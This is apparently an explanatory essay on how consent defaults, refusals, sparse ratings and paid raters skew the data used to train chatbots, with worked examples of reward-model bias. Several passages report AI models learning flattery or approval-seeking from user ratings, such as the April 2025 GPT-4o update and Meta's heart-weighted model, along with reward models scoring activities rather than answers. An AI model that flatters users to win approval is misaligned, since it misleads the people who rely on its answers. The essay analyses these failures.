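A lottery selected some participants to trade for real, and a computer drew a price between $0 and $95. If the price was at least as high as a selected person's minimum, that person downloaded the data from Facebook, sent it to the researchers and received the drawn price.

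Under these rules, people do best by stating their true minimum. If someone whose minimum is $40 asks for $60 and the computer draws $50, they miss a sale that would have left them $10 better off. If they ask for $20 and it draws $30, they must sell for $10 less than the data are worth to them. People whose minimum is above $95 have no reason to state it exactly, because the computer never offers more than $95 and any figure above that results in no sale.

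Lin and Strulov-Shlain then varied two features of the price list at random. Some people saw "yes" already selected at every price, as in an opt-out default. Others saw "no" already selected, as in an opt-in default, and a third group had to choose for themselves. Separately, half of the lists ran from $0 to $50 and half from $50 to $100. The price range works as an anchor, a number that influences people's judgment even though it is no evidence of what their data are worth.

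The published version of the study reports that valuations were 22% lower under the opt-out default than under the opt-in default, and 37% lower with the lower price range than with the higher one. These figures depend on how the analysis treats people who would not accept any price. In the 2023 version, capping answers at $100 gives reductions of 14% for the default and 53% for the price range. A higher cap increases the effect of the default and reduces the effect of the price range.

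The larger percentages are probably somewhat overstated. The 2023 version reads them directly from the coefficients of a model of the logarithm of each valuation, a shortcut that is accurate only for small changes. For example, a coefficient of −0.53 means a fall of about 41%, not 53%. If the published figures use the same shortcut, the anchor's effect is nearer 31% and the default's nearer 20%. Both are still large for features that don't affect what happens to the data. In dollars, with answers capped at $100, the lower price range reduced the average valuation by about $16 and the opt-out default by about $5.

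Still, people consistently asked for more money for their list of friends and followers (an average of $77, with the same cap) than for their survey answers ($49), and more for a long posting history than for a short one. About 32% would not sell their list of friends at any price, but only 4% would sell nothing. Most people who refuse are therefore selective about the kind of data, while a chatbot's training setting usually makes them accept or refuse for all their typed conversations at once.

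The low price range also unintentionally raised the share of "not at any price" answers from 15.5% to 21.2%. Some people may have found the low offers insulting. Lin and Strulov-Shlain also suggest that people whose minimum was far above the listed prices chose this answer to avoid working out a number.

### More data from a narrower group

Companies usually choose the design that persuades the most people to share, but whether the data is representative depends on whom the design persuades. In the experiment, younger, poorer and less educated people valued their data less, and the design of the price list influenced them more. A design that lowers the price everyone puts on their data can therefore add more people from the groups that were already sharing the most.

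The following example uses invented figures for 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people.

| Design of the request | Younger people who share | Older people who share | Total | Younger people's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 400 | 200 | 600 | 67% |
| Persuasive | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Nearly everyone agrees | 950 | 850 | 1,800 | 53% |

The persuasive design collects two-thirds more data than the neutral one, but the data represent older people even less well. This gap mostly disappears when nearly everyone consents, because few younger people are left to add and the remaining new data come from older people.

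Lin and Strulov-Shlain used their participants' answers to simulate a company buying data, and found that the consent design affected both how much data the company collected and how representative it was. For each price between $20 and $90, they worked out who would sell under each design and compared the sellers' demographics with those of all participants. Switching from the design that collected the most data to the one that gave the most representative sample reduced the average bias by 46% and the volume of data by only 8%. The gap between the two designs was widest when few participants sold their data and narrowed as the share selling approached 100%. The 46% figure may be slightly too high, because the simulation picked the best of six designs at each price and tested it on the same participants.

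This warning applies less to chatbots, because chatbot companies rely on defaults and seldom offer users money for their conversations. People who valued their data least were much more easily influenced by the price range (a correlation of −0.46), but they were not more influenced by the default (−0.04). An opt-out default that keeps nearly everyone in the data should make the data more representative of all users. It could still change the mix somewhat, because even if it lowers everyone's price equally, it adds more people from whichever group had more members close to agreeing.

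The simulation also measured only characteristics such as age, income and education. A sample can match the public on all of these and still lack the people who ask about debt or addiction, if they are the ones who change the setting.

### How many people refuse, and who they are

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft do not state in these policies how many users refuse to let their conversations be used for training. The closest figure is the 7% in the small UK survey by Malki and colleagues. Studies of targeted advertising and health records measure behaviour better, but those settings differ from chatbots in important ways.

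Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, studied AdChoices, a programme that puts an icon on online adverts. People can click it to refuse adverts based on their browsing. In records from an advertising exchange, only 0.23% of adverts shown in the United States went to people who had refused. These people tended to be more technologically sophisticated than others.

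That percentage counts adverts, so if people who refuse browse less than others, it understates their share of users. AdChoices also relied on cookies, small files in the browser, so clearing them could erase the refusal. A chatbot setting is easier to find and stays with the account, so more people probably use it. Even so, given the advertising result, it seems unlikely that a large share of users would refuse through a menu they have no particular reason to open.

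Research on health records shows that more patients' data is available when they are included by default. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data in Scientific Research* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies. On average, 84% of patients consented when researchers needed permission first, and about 97% remained in the data when patients had to object to be excluded. One study used both procedures and found a far larger difference, with 21% consenting under opt-in and 95.6% under opt-out. This comparison is more informative because the averages come from different studies with different patients, and some of the opt-in studies asked people in person.

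A simple formula shows how refusal affects the data:

average among people who permit − average among everyone = share who refuse × (average among people who permit − average among people who refuse)

Suppose 50% of the people who permit training ask about health, compared with 70% of those who refuse. If 79% refuse, as in the opt-in half of that study, the data understate the share of people who ask about health by about 16 percentage points. If 4.4% refuse, as in the opt-out half, the error is less than one point. The difference between those who permit training and those who refuse may be larger under opt-out, because people who take the trouble to object are probably more unusual than people who ignore a request. But with 4.4% refusing, the error cannot exceed 4.4 points, even if every refuser asks about health and nobody else does.

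This reassurance applies to averages across all users. A group that makes up 2% of users could disappear from the data even if only 7% of all users refuse. This might happen to people with a particular reason to fear exposure, such as undocumented migrants or patients with a stigmatised illness. The formula also doesn't account for people who permit training but write guardedly.

It is also hard to guess who will refuse. In the health studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, people who consented under opt-in were more often men and tended to have more education and higher incomes. On Facebook, better educated and richer people asked for more money for their data, so they would be less likely to share at a given price. Both findings can be right, since donating records to medical research is a different decision from selling a list of friends to advertisers. *Written informed consent and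 selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho and colleagues, 2009), an earlier review of 17 studies, found that consenters often differed from other patients in age, sex, income or health, but in no consistent direction. A chatbot company would have to measure how its own refusers differ. It could do this without reading their chats, by comparing their age, country and subscription with those of other users.

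### Refusals that platforms make for their users

A recorded refusal may also reflect somebody else's decision. Website operators can tell AI companies not to train on their pages, usually with a line in robots.txt, a file that instructs automated visitors. European copyright law lets content owners reserve their rights through machine-readable signals like this one.

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked who had written these lines. In October 2026 he collected the files of 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites. The share that refused AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. He then compared each file with the templates that web platforms supply to customers, to distinguish platform defaults, settings that site owners had switched on, and files written for a single site.

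Czech websites are more than five times as likely as German ones to refuse AI training, mostly because of one company's default setting. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, refuses on its customers' behalf unless they change the setting. Its template accounts for 78% of the Czech refusals, and without it the Czech rate would be 0.84%. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the refusal line appeared on 23 of them between early August and mid-September 2026. Thousands of Czech shops began to refuse within a few weeks, probably without their owners doing anything.

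The study also shows how much more a default achieves than an optional setting:

| Platform | Who starts the refusal | Sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | The platform, unless the owner objects | 95% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | The platform, unless the owner objects | 60–67% |
| Cloudflare (managed robots.txt) | The owner | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace | The owner | 0.2% |

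Owners who choose different platforms may differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due entirely to the default. Lawenda also identified the platforms from the same files that contain the refusals, so shops that had replaced their platform's file counted as having no platform. This probably exaggerates the defaults' reach. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of roughly thirtyfold or more.

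Chatbot companies, unlike Shoptet, set their defaults to permit AI training. A ChatGPT user's permission is weak evidence that they approve of it, especially as many users don't know that their conversations are used. A Shoptet shop's refusal is likewise weak evidence that its owner objects. Settings that people have changed are better evidence of their wishes. It is unsettled in Europe whether a platform's default legally counts as the shop owner's decision.

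Refusals are also easy to undercount. Lawenda's lists of websites came from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages and supplies much of the text used to train AI models. Sites that block its crawler rarely appear in its records. When he drew a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains instead, 4.30% of the sites refused, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Researchers who study public collections of chatbot conversations have the same problem, because the collections contain no record of the people who refused to contribute.

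### Permission that outlasts its terms

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude conversations only if users had switched training on. It then moved to an opt-out default, as Wheeler reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Anthropic's help page says that it uses chats if "you choose to allow" it, which is compatible with Wheeler's description only if leaving a switch on counts as choosing. Comparing Claude data from before and after the change therefore means comparing people who volunteered with people who did not object, even if trust in Anthropic stayed the same.

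Withdrawing consent mostly affects future data. OpenAI and Microsoft apply a refusal to new conversations. OpenAI removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless it has a legal or security duty to keep the chat or has already separated it from the user's account (*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*). If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. A company may therefore hold conversations for years from people who have since lost trust in it. This maintains the company's supply of data for a while, but the data will increasingly reflect what people were willing to share in the past.

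A sale can change who holds the data. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters and AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankrupt company's records can be among its most valuable assets, and Character.AI's included years of intimate conversations. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI then said that the service would continue and that user data would move with it.

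Someone who confided in a Character.AI companion in 2024 may have trusted that company, or at least known which company it was, but they could not have judged a buyer not yet identified. A new owner can keep the privacy policy unchanged and still be a company that the user would have refused. Asking every user again would solve this problem, but it would amount to an opt-in default, and the health study suggests that most people might not reply.

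The sale excludes the accounts and data of people under 18. Character.AI had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, so there are strong reasons to protect this group. But if the buyer trains a companion chatbot on the conversations it acquires, the training data will include little about how teenagers talk to such chatbots, except from teenagers who gave a false age.

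## How people rate and behave when they know they are training an AI

People who let an AI train on their conversations may not behave as they normally would. If they know that the AI will learn from them, they may try to teach it something. Their choices then show how they want the AI to behave, which can differ from how they would act if nobody were collecting data. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations, is an extreme case. As Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recount in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours.

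Treiman, Ho and Kool used a bargaining game to test whether people who don't want to cause trouble also change their behaviour when they train an AI.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. Both players receive the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and neither receives anything otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. Because a responder who rejects an offer gives up a known amount of money, researchers can measure how much people will give up for fairness.

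In the 2023 experiments, participants from Prolific played 24 rounds as responders, half with an AI and half with what they understood to be another person. The sum was $10, and offers ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers classed offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told randomly selected participants that their choices would train an AI, and reminded them in every round with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group saw no webcam and was told nothing about training.

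| Group | People | What the researchers told them about the AI | Fall in acceptance of unfair offers, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, training | 110 | They would play it in a later session | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Experiment 2, training for self | 127 | They would play it in a later session | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, training for others | 107 | Only other people would play it | 0.69 |

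The last column is calculated from the published t-tests. If acceptance rates follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.36 means a random person from the training group accepts fewer unfair offers than a random person from the control group about 60% of the time. For a gap of 0.69, the figure is about 69%.

People who would never meet the AI rejected unfair offers about as often as people who would, so the prospect of better offers later does not explain the change. Treiman and colleagues considered another selfish motive, that people may have trained a fair AI in the hope that others would do the same for them. A later variant counts against this, since the results were very similar when participants heard that nobody in the study would play the AI, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work.

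Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one round, chosen at random from 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen and less than a cent on average. A WashU press release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, describes the cost of fairness as "a few bucks", which does not fit these stakes. In other ultimatum games, people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink or vanish if fairness were expensive.

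### Five experiments and a lasting change

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. In all five, people changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often.

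Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, though people may also have remembered what they did the first time and wanted to be consistent. Under either explanation, if a company announced that it had stopped training on chats, its users might not return at once to their earlier behaviour, and data collected after the announcement could still reflect how they behaved during the training period.

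It is less clear whether participants meant to teach the AI anything. The researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool says in the WashU release that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking about the consequences. The webcam picture also complicates the result because it appeared only in the training groups. A reminder of being watched could make people act more properly even without an AI to train, as the conformity account of chilling effects predicts.

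*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested how much people calculate when they train an AI. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would make in a later session. Those who expected to make the later offers themselves could have earned the most by accepting low offers, because they would have collected the money at once and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

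Even an unplanned change in people's behaviour can alter what an AI learns. Suppose an AI offers people a share of $10, keeps the rest if they accept, and learns from their responses how likely each offer is to succeed. In ordinary play, 75% of people accept $3 and everyone accepts $5. Offering $3 earns the AI an average of 0.75 × $7 = $5.25, compared with $5 for an even split, so it learns to offer $3. If only 65% accept $3 during training, that offer earns an average of $4.55, and the AI learns to split evenly. It is then fairer, but it underestimates how often people outside training would accept $3.

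### Consent, awareness and reading

Privacy laws increasingly require companies to disclose AI training and obtain consent, and these requirements could change the behaviour recorded in the data. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) separated three ways this might happen. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, people may behave differently simply because they know about the training, or the change may depend on their reading how the data will be used.

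In the first experiment, some participants could decide whether to let their choices train an AI and whether to read about the training. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, brief and detailed notices produced similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour, so shortening a notice may do little to prevent the change.

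These results are consistent with the earlier ones. The 2023 participants learned about the training from their instructions and saw a reminder in every round, so they could hardly ignore it, whereas a notice that people can skip affects only some of them.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure changes the data only when people engage with it. The difference between readers and non-readers is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because people chose whether to read the notice about data use. Those who read it may already have cared more about fair treatment and might have rejected more unfair offers without it.

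In either case, the data contain two groups that behave differently, and a developer who doesn't record who read the notice can't tell them apart. If 20% of people read the notice and reject 70% of unfair offers, while the other 80% reject 50%, the overall rejection rate is 54%, which describes neither group. Suppose the developer then moves the notice and 60% of people read it. If reading causes the difference, the rate rises to 62%, and the developer could mistake the effect of a page layout change for a change in public opinion. If the original readers already behaved differently and reading has no effect, the rate stays at 54%.

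### From the game to a chatbot

Rejecting an offer in the game costs money and punishes the other player, whereas clicking thumbs-down on a chatbot's response takes only a moment and, on some products, gives up the privacy of the conversation. Users who want to steer a chatbot can therefore do so with less sacrifice than participants in the game. But far fewer users have training in mind while they type. Most people in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant was trained on their conversations, and no chatbot reminds users of this at every message.

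The game also has one obvious measure of fairness, and most people roughly agree on it. Chatbot users disagree about how blunt, cautious or political an answer should be, so their attempts to teach a model might partly cancel out. Treiman and colleagues limit their claims to situations that resemble the game.

These experiments also did not vary trust. No company stood to profit from the participants' choices, and the behaviour that changed was a preference for fairness. Someone who distrusts OpenAI might rate carelessly or mislead the company on purpose, but the experiments do not measure how often that happens. They do show that consenting, well-meaning people can supply unrepresentative data.

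### Who rates answers, and when

Most users never rate anything, so the few who do are unusually influential. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied an AI coding assistant that Google built for its own developers. Over nine weeks, 372 regular users sent about 36,000 prompts in 6,300 conversations. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 answers, or 0.6%, in about 120 conversations. Even if each of those conversations belonged to a different developer, two-thirds of the developers rated nothing.

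These people worked for Google, which collected the ratings, and the conversations were about code, so distrust of how Google handles data is unlikely to explain so few clicks. Nam and colleagues attribute them to a lack of motivation to interrupt work, which could also explain a low rating rate on a public chatbot.

Ratings are even rarer on Meta AI, where users can press and hold a message to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages receive one. Hearts cluster in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and what Meta's researchers call "AI bonding", and people often use them to end a chat warmly.

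Written reactions, by contrast, are more often negative than positive. When Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of developers' follow-up prompts, it classed about 7% of all prompts as negative and 1% as positive. (It agreed with human judges on three-quarters of a test sample.) *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a similar imbalance in two public collections of chatbot conversations, with frequent complaints in later messages and little praise. People have more practical reason to complain than to praise, because a correction may get them a better answer. A chatbot's developer would therefore form a very different view of it from hearts alone than from follow-up messages alone.

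The design of the product also affects what people report. In a project with the shopping site eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. Eight had no way to give feedback. Nearly all the others had a way to give negative feedback, but options for positive feedback were less common or less detailed. In some mobile versions, users could only complain, and in others they could give no feedback even though the web version allowed it. People who use a product only on their phones may therefore have less say in how it changes.

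Frik and colleagues also interviewed 13 eBay users as they tried out a new feedback form. When they imagined a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. If users of other products do the same, thumbs ratings will contain plenty of evidence about unhelpful answers but too little about dangerous ones.

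Some participants doubted that anyone at the company would read their feedback or fix the problem. This distrust differs from a lack of data trust, since a person can trust eBay to keep a comment safe and still expect the company to ignore it. A feedback form that seemed designed for AI features made participants more hopeful, which suggests that a company can raise this kind of trust without changing its privacy policy. The participants came from an eBay user panel and received $50 each, so they probably did not include people who had given up on the company.

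A survey of ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (2024) suggests that the feedback buttons appeal more to people who use the product often, have experience with it and know something about AI or data science. Frik and colleagues describe user feedback as potentially more representative than the judgments of trained raters. It could be, because anyone can click the buttons, but feedback that comes mostly from a small, knowledgeable minority is not yet more representative.

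Developers have known about the problem for years. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a system for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, that learned to predict the score a user would give a conversation. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that ignoring conversations without scores introduced "a significant bias" into the reward model. Meta's system instead labelled each message by whether it had received a heart. This is not obviously better, because an answer to someone who never gives hearts got the same label as an answer the user disliked.

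### How approval rewards flattery

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that ratings can mislead a developer even when users are sincere. Training combines several scores, and the outcome depends on their weights:

total score = quality + w × expected approval

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and each answer's reward is its quality score plus w times its expected approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for expected approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher reward when w is 0.3 (0.95 to 0.87), but the flattering answer does when w is 0.6 (1.14 to 1.10). The two tie at w = 0.5, so a small increase past that point changes which answer the model learns to give. Reducing the influence of the quality score, as OpenAI believes its update did, has the same effect as raising w.

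This also helps explain why testing missed the problem. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its trial with users favoured a model that people enjoy, and the company had no test specifically for flattery before launch. It has since promised to add one and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also proposed an "alpha" phase in which users could volunteer to try new models. That would give OpenAI earlier warnings, but they would come from the kind of enthusiast who already supplies most of the ratings.

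Meta's experiment shows the trade-off more directly, because Han and colleagues deliberately varied the weight on the predicted chance of a heart. They trained three versions of a model, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the highest. Starting from a rate of 0.1%, a 28% rise means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the model's tone became noticeably more bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, a model can learn to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

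Training on approval can teach a model habits other than flattery. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes penalised a model for correctly refusing a request, since people seldom reward a refusal. In the public conversations studied in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, possibly because some users thank a chatbot for going along with an offensive request.

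Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on building chatbots with invented personalities, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it. A model trained on those clicks learns to answer at length instead of asking. The developers also found that the share of positive ratings varied greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the activity rather than judging the answer. They concluded that such signals were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

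All of these problems can occur without distrust. Even if every user trusted OpenAI completely and rated every answer sincerely, the ratings could still favour flattery, because people like it at the moment they rate. Winning back trust would bring in more ratings but wouldn't correct this bias. Distrust could make the bias worse if the people who dislike flattery are the first to stop rating, but OpenAI's account doesn't break down who gave ratings.

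### Exaggerating to move the average

A user can also rate insincerely. Imagine that five people report how blunt a chatbot's criticism should be, from 0 to 10, and the company trains the model to match their average. Their honest answers are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, which average 5.4. If the person who wants 7 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 6.0, which is closer to what she wants, and the company cannot tell that she exaggerated.

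If the other four exaggerate too, the five reports might settle at 0, 2, 3, 10 and 10, where nobody can get a result they prefer by changing only their own report. The average is 5.0, not far from the honest figure, but the records make the public look sharply divided when everyone wanted something near the middle.

Using the median, or middle report, removes the incentive. If everyone reports honestly, the median is 5. Whatever the person who wants 7 reports, the median is still 5. The person who wants 4 can move it, but only by reporting more than 5, which takes it further from 4. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described a family of rules with this property for when each person has one favourite point on a scale and likes other points less the further they are from it. The random price in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's Facebook experiment also makes honesty the best policy, though for selling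 data rather than rating answers.

Such rules have drawbacks. The median ignores how far people are from the result, so if three people want 5 and two want 0, the median is 5, just as it would be if those two wanted 4. Such rules also rarely fit the whole problem, because chatbot answers vary in many ways at once. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when people can rank three or more options in any order and any option can win, every rule that leaves nothing to chance either lets one person always decide the result or sometimes rewards a false report. A company can therefore reduce the incentive to exaggerate but cannot, in general, eliminate it.

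Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons leave less room for exaggeration than a ten-point scale, but they do not prevent it. Someone who wants a blunter chatbot can always pick the blunter answer, even when it is too blunt for their own taste, or rate far more often than other people.

When there are millions of ratings, one person has almost no influence and little reason to try to skew them. Ratings on rare topics are easier to skew. At Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, a topic with 20,000 messages would receive about 20 hearts, so ten determined people who each added one would supply a third of the new total. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, but they left such examples in their training data because filtering out unsafe ones had brought little improvement.

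The theory assumes that raters work out what serves them best, but the ultimatum game experiments cast doubt on this. Participants rejected low offers even when accepting them would have earned more money both immediately and later. If people also rate by intuition, a rule that makes it in their interest to be honest may change their behaviour less than the theory predicts, and models of strategic rating may overstate how often people rate strategically.

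### Paid raters

Paid raters, by contrast, supply judgments whether or not they like the product. Distrust of their employer is more likely to affect the quality of their work than to make them refuse it. The participants in the ultimatum games were online workers paid a base rate of $8.50 an hour, and they gave up small bonuses when they thought they were shaping an AI. So paid workers can let their own views about how an AI should behave affect the data, at least when they lose very little money by doing so.

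Low effort is a more ordinary risk, and chatbots have made it easier to hide. A rater can paste two answers into a chatbot, ask which is better, and submit the reply as a human judgment. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial registered by researchers at Columbia University and the University of Illinois, aims to measure how pay and performance bonuses affect this behaviour among survey workers. It separates two problems: low-quality or automated respondents entering the sample, and human workers using AI in place of their own answers. Higher pay could worsen the first by attracting more bots, but reduce the second by giving honest workers more to lose. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026 and has no results yet.

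People may be less honest when their work involves little human contact. Treiman and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal in which people were more likely to cheat in a coin-tossing task when they reported the results to a machine rather than to a person. Many raters likewise submit their work through a web page and may never speak to whoever uses it.

If raters do use AI, the preference data will partly reflect a chatbot's choices instead of their own. Suppose people have no preference between long and short answers, but a popular chatbot picks the longer one 80% of the time. If 30% of raters rely on it, the longer answer wins 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher.

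Companies often check quality by looking for raters who agree with one another, which could make this problem worse. In the example, two people judging for themselves agree half the time, but two who rely on the chatbot agree at least 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A company that keeps the raters who agree most would therefore tend to keep the ones using AI. Paying a bonus for agreement has a similar flaw. It rewards raters for guessing what the majority will say, so someone with an unusual but sincere opinion loses money by stating it.

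Poor treatment could have the same effect as such a bonus. A rater who expects the employer to withhold pay for unpopular answers has a reason to choose the safe answer, and a rater who fears dismissal has a reason not to mention that the instructions are confusing. These are inferences from incentives, not findings. To test them, researchers would give the same comparisons to workers on the same pay and vary only how reliably the employer pays and handles complaints. Pay would need to be equal because a badly paid worker may cut corners without distrusting anyone.

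## How selective sharing biases a reward model

When people stay away, refuse permission or rate carelessly, they change the comparisons a company uses to train its reward model. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot about back pain. In answer A, the chatbot asks for the user's medical history before giving advice. In answer B, it gives general advice without asking anything personal. Trusting people make up 60% of the population, and 65% of them prefer A. Wary people make up the other 40%, and only 20% of them prefer A. Overall, 47% of the population prefers A, so B is more popular. But trusting people share their ratings 80% of the time, and wary people only 20%.

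### From votes to scores

The standard formula linking two answers' scores to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

During training, software adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of the ratings favours A, the best fit is the one that predicts a probability of p. Solving the rule for the scores gives:

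score of A − score of B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

An even split gives a difference of 0, a 65% share gives +0.62, and a 20% share gives −1.39. A real model is trained on few ratings of any one pair and generalises from similar prompts, so it only approximates these values.

The rule assumes that people have the same underlying tastes and that their choices differ only by chance. When tastes differ, fitting the rule amounts to holding a vote, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as a hidden assumption about social choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. With two answers, the majority's choice gets the higher score, even if the majority prefers it only slightly. In this example, "wrong" means only that the model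 gives the higher score to the answer that fewer people want.

### How large the error is

Let s be a person's chance of sharing a rating, let y be 1 if they prefer A and 0 if they prefer B, and let E stand for the average over the population. People appear in the data in proportion to s, so the share of recorded ratings that favours A is E[s × y] ÷ E[s]. Subtracting the true share, E[y], gives the error:

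error = (E[s × y] − E[s] × E[y]) ÷ E[s] = Cov(s, y) ÷ E[s]

The covariance, Cov(s, y), is positive when people who prefer A are more likely to share. *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity* (Bethlehem, 2012) gives the same formula for surveys that some people don't answer. The example works out as follows for 1,000 people.

| Group | People | Prefer A | Share a rating | Recorded for A | Recorded for B |
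|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 600 | 390 | 480 | 312 | 168 |
| Wary | 400 | 80 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 470 (47%) | 560 | 328 (58.6%) | 232 (41.4%) |

The covariance is 0.328 − 0.56 × 0.47 = 0.0648. Dividing it by 0.56 gives an error of 11.6 percentage points. The difference between the scores should be −0.12 but is +0.35, so the reward model prefers the answer that asks for a medical history.

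Reinforcement learning then enlarges the mistake. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving far from its starting point, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches its optimum:

odds of giving A after training = odds before training × e^(score difference ÷ β)

Starting from even odds with β = 0.1, the chatbot would give answer A 23% of the time if it learned from everyone's ratings, but it gives A 97% of the time when trained on the ratings people shared. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar argument about flattery. Optimisation can amplify a bias but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the learned reward and the feedback behind it.

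The ranking reverses easily here because the public is almost evenly divided. If trusting people shared a third more often than wary people, the recorded ratings would split evenly, and any wider gap would put A ahead. The example assumes a fourfold gap, much larger than the research on privacy concern suggests. Baruh's meta-analysis implies sharing rates in a ratio of 54 to 46, which would raise A's share only to 48.7% and leave B ahead. A fourfold gap is more plausible for sensitive questions, or where small differences in use, permission and candour compound.

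Bethlehem warns that low response rates allow larger errors. If 60% of people respond, the error can't exceed about 0.8 standard deviations of whatever the survey measures. In a Dutch web survey, 170,000 people, or about 1.3% of adults, chose to respond. The limit there was 8.6 standard deviations, which is too large to constrain the error on a yes-or-no question. But a low rate doesn't create an error by itself. If trusting people shared 0.8% of their ratings and wary people 0.2%, A's share of the data would still be 58.6%, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. The rarity of ratings on products such as Meta AI is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show that those ratings are biased.

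### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting counts underrepresented groups more heavily. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the data. Trusting people supply 85.7% of the recorded ratings, so each of their ratings counts as 0.7. Wary people supply 14.3%, so each of theirs counts as 2.8. The weighted votes for A are then 0.7 × 312 + 2.8 × 16 = 263.2 out of 560, or 47%, so B correctly wins.

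This works because the wary people who share have the same preferences as the wary people who don't. Schnell, Noack and Torregroza (2017) explain that estimates remain biased if what a survey measures is related to why people are missing and the observed data can't explain that relation.

Suppose wary people who prefer A share 40% of the time, perhaps because they mind personal questions less, while wary people who prefer B share 15% of the time. The group's overall rate is still 20%, so the company sees 80 wary contributors as before. But 32 of them now favour A, up from 16, and reweighting multiplies the weight of these unrepresentative votes by 2.8.

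| How wary people share | A's share of the data | After reweighting | Score difference after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, whatever they prefer | 58.6% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 40% if they prefer A, 15% if they prefer B | 61.4% | 55% | +0.20 |
| Never | 65% | 65% | +0.62 |

If no wary people share, the company has no ratings from them to weight. It could calculate only that A's true share lies between 39%, if every wary person prefers B, and 79%, if every wary person prefers A. Paying raters doesn't necessarily supply the missing ratings, because chatbot users are heavily overrepresented among paid annotators too, as *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) points out.

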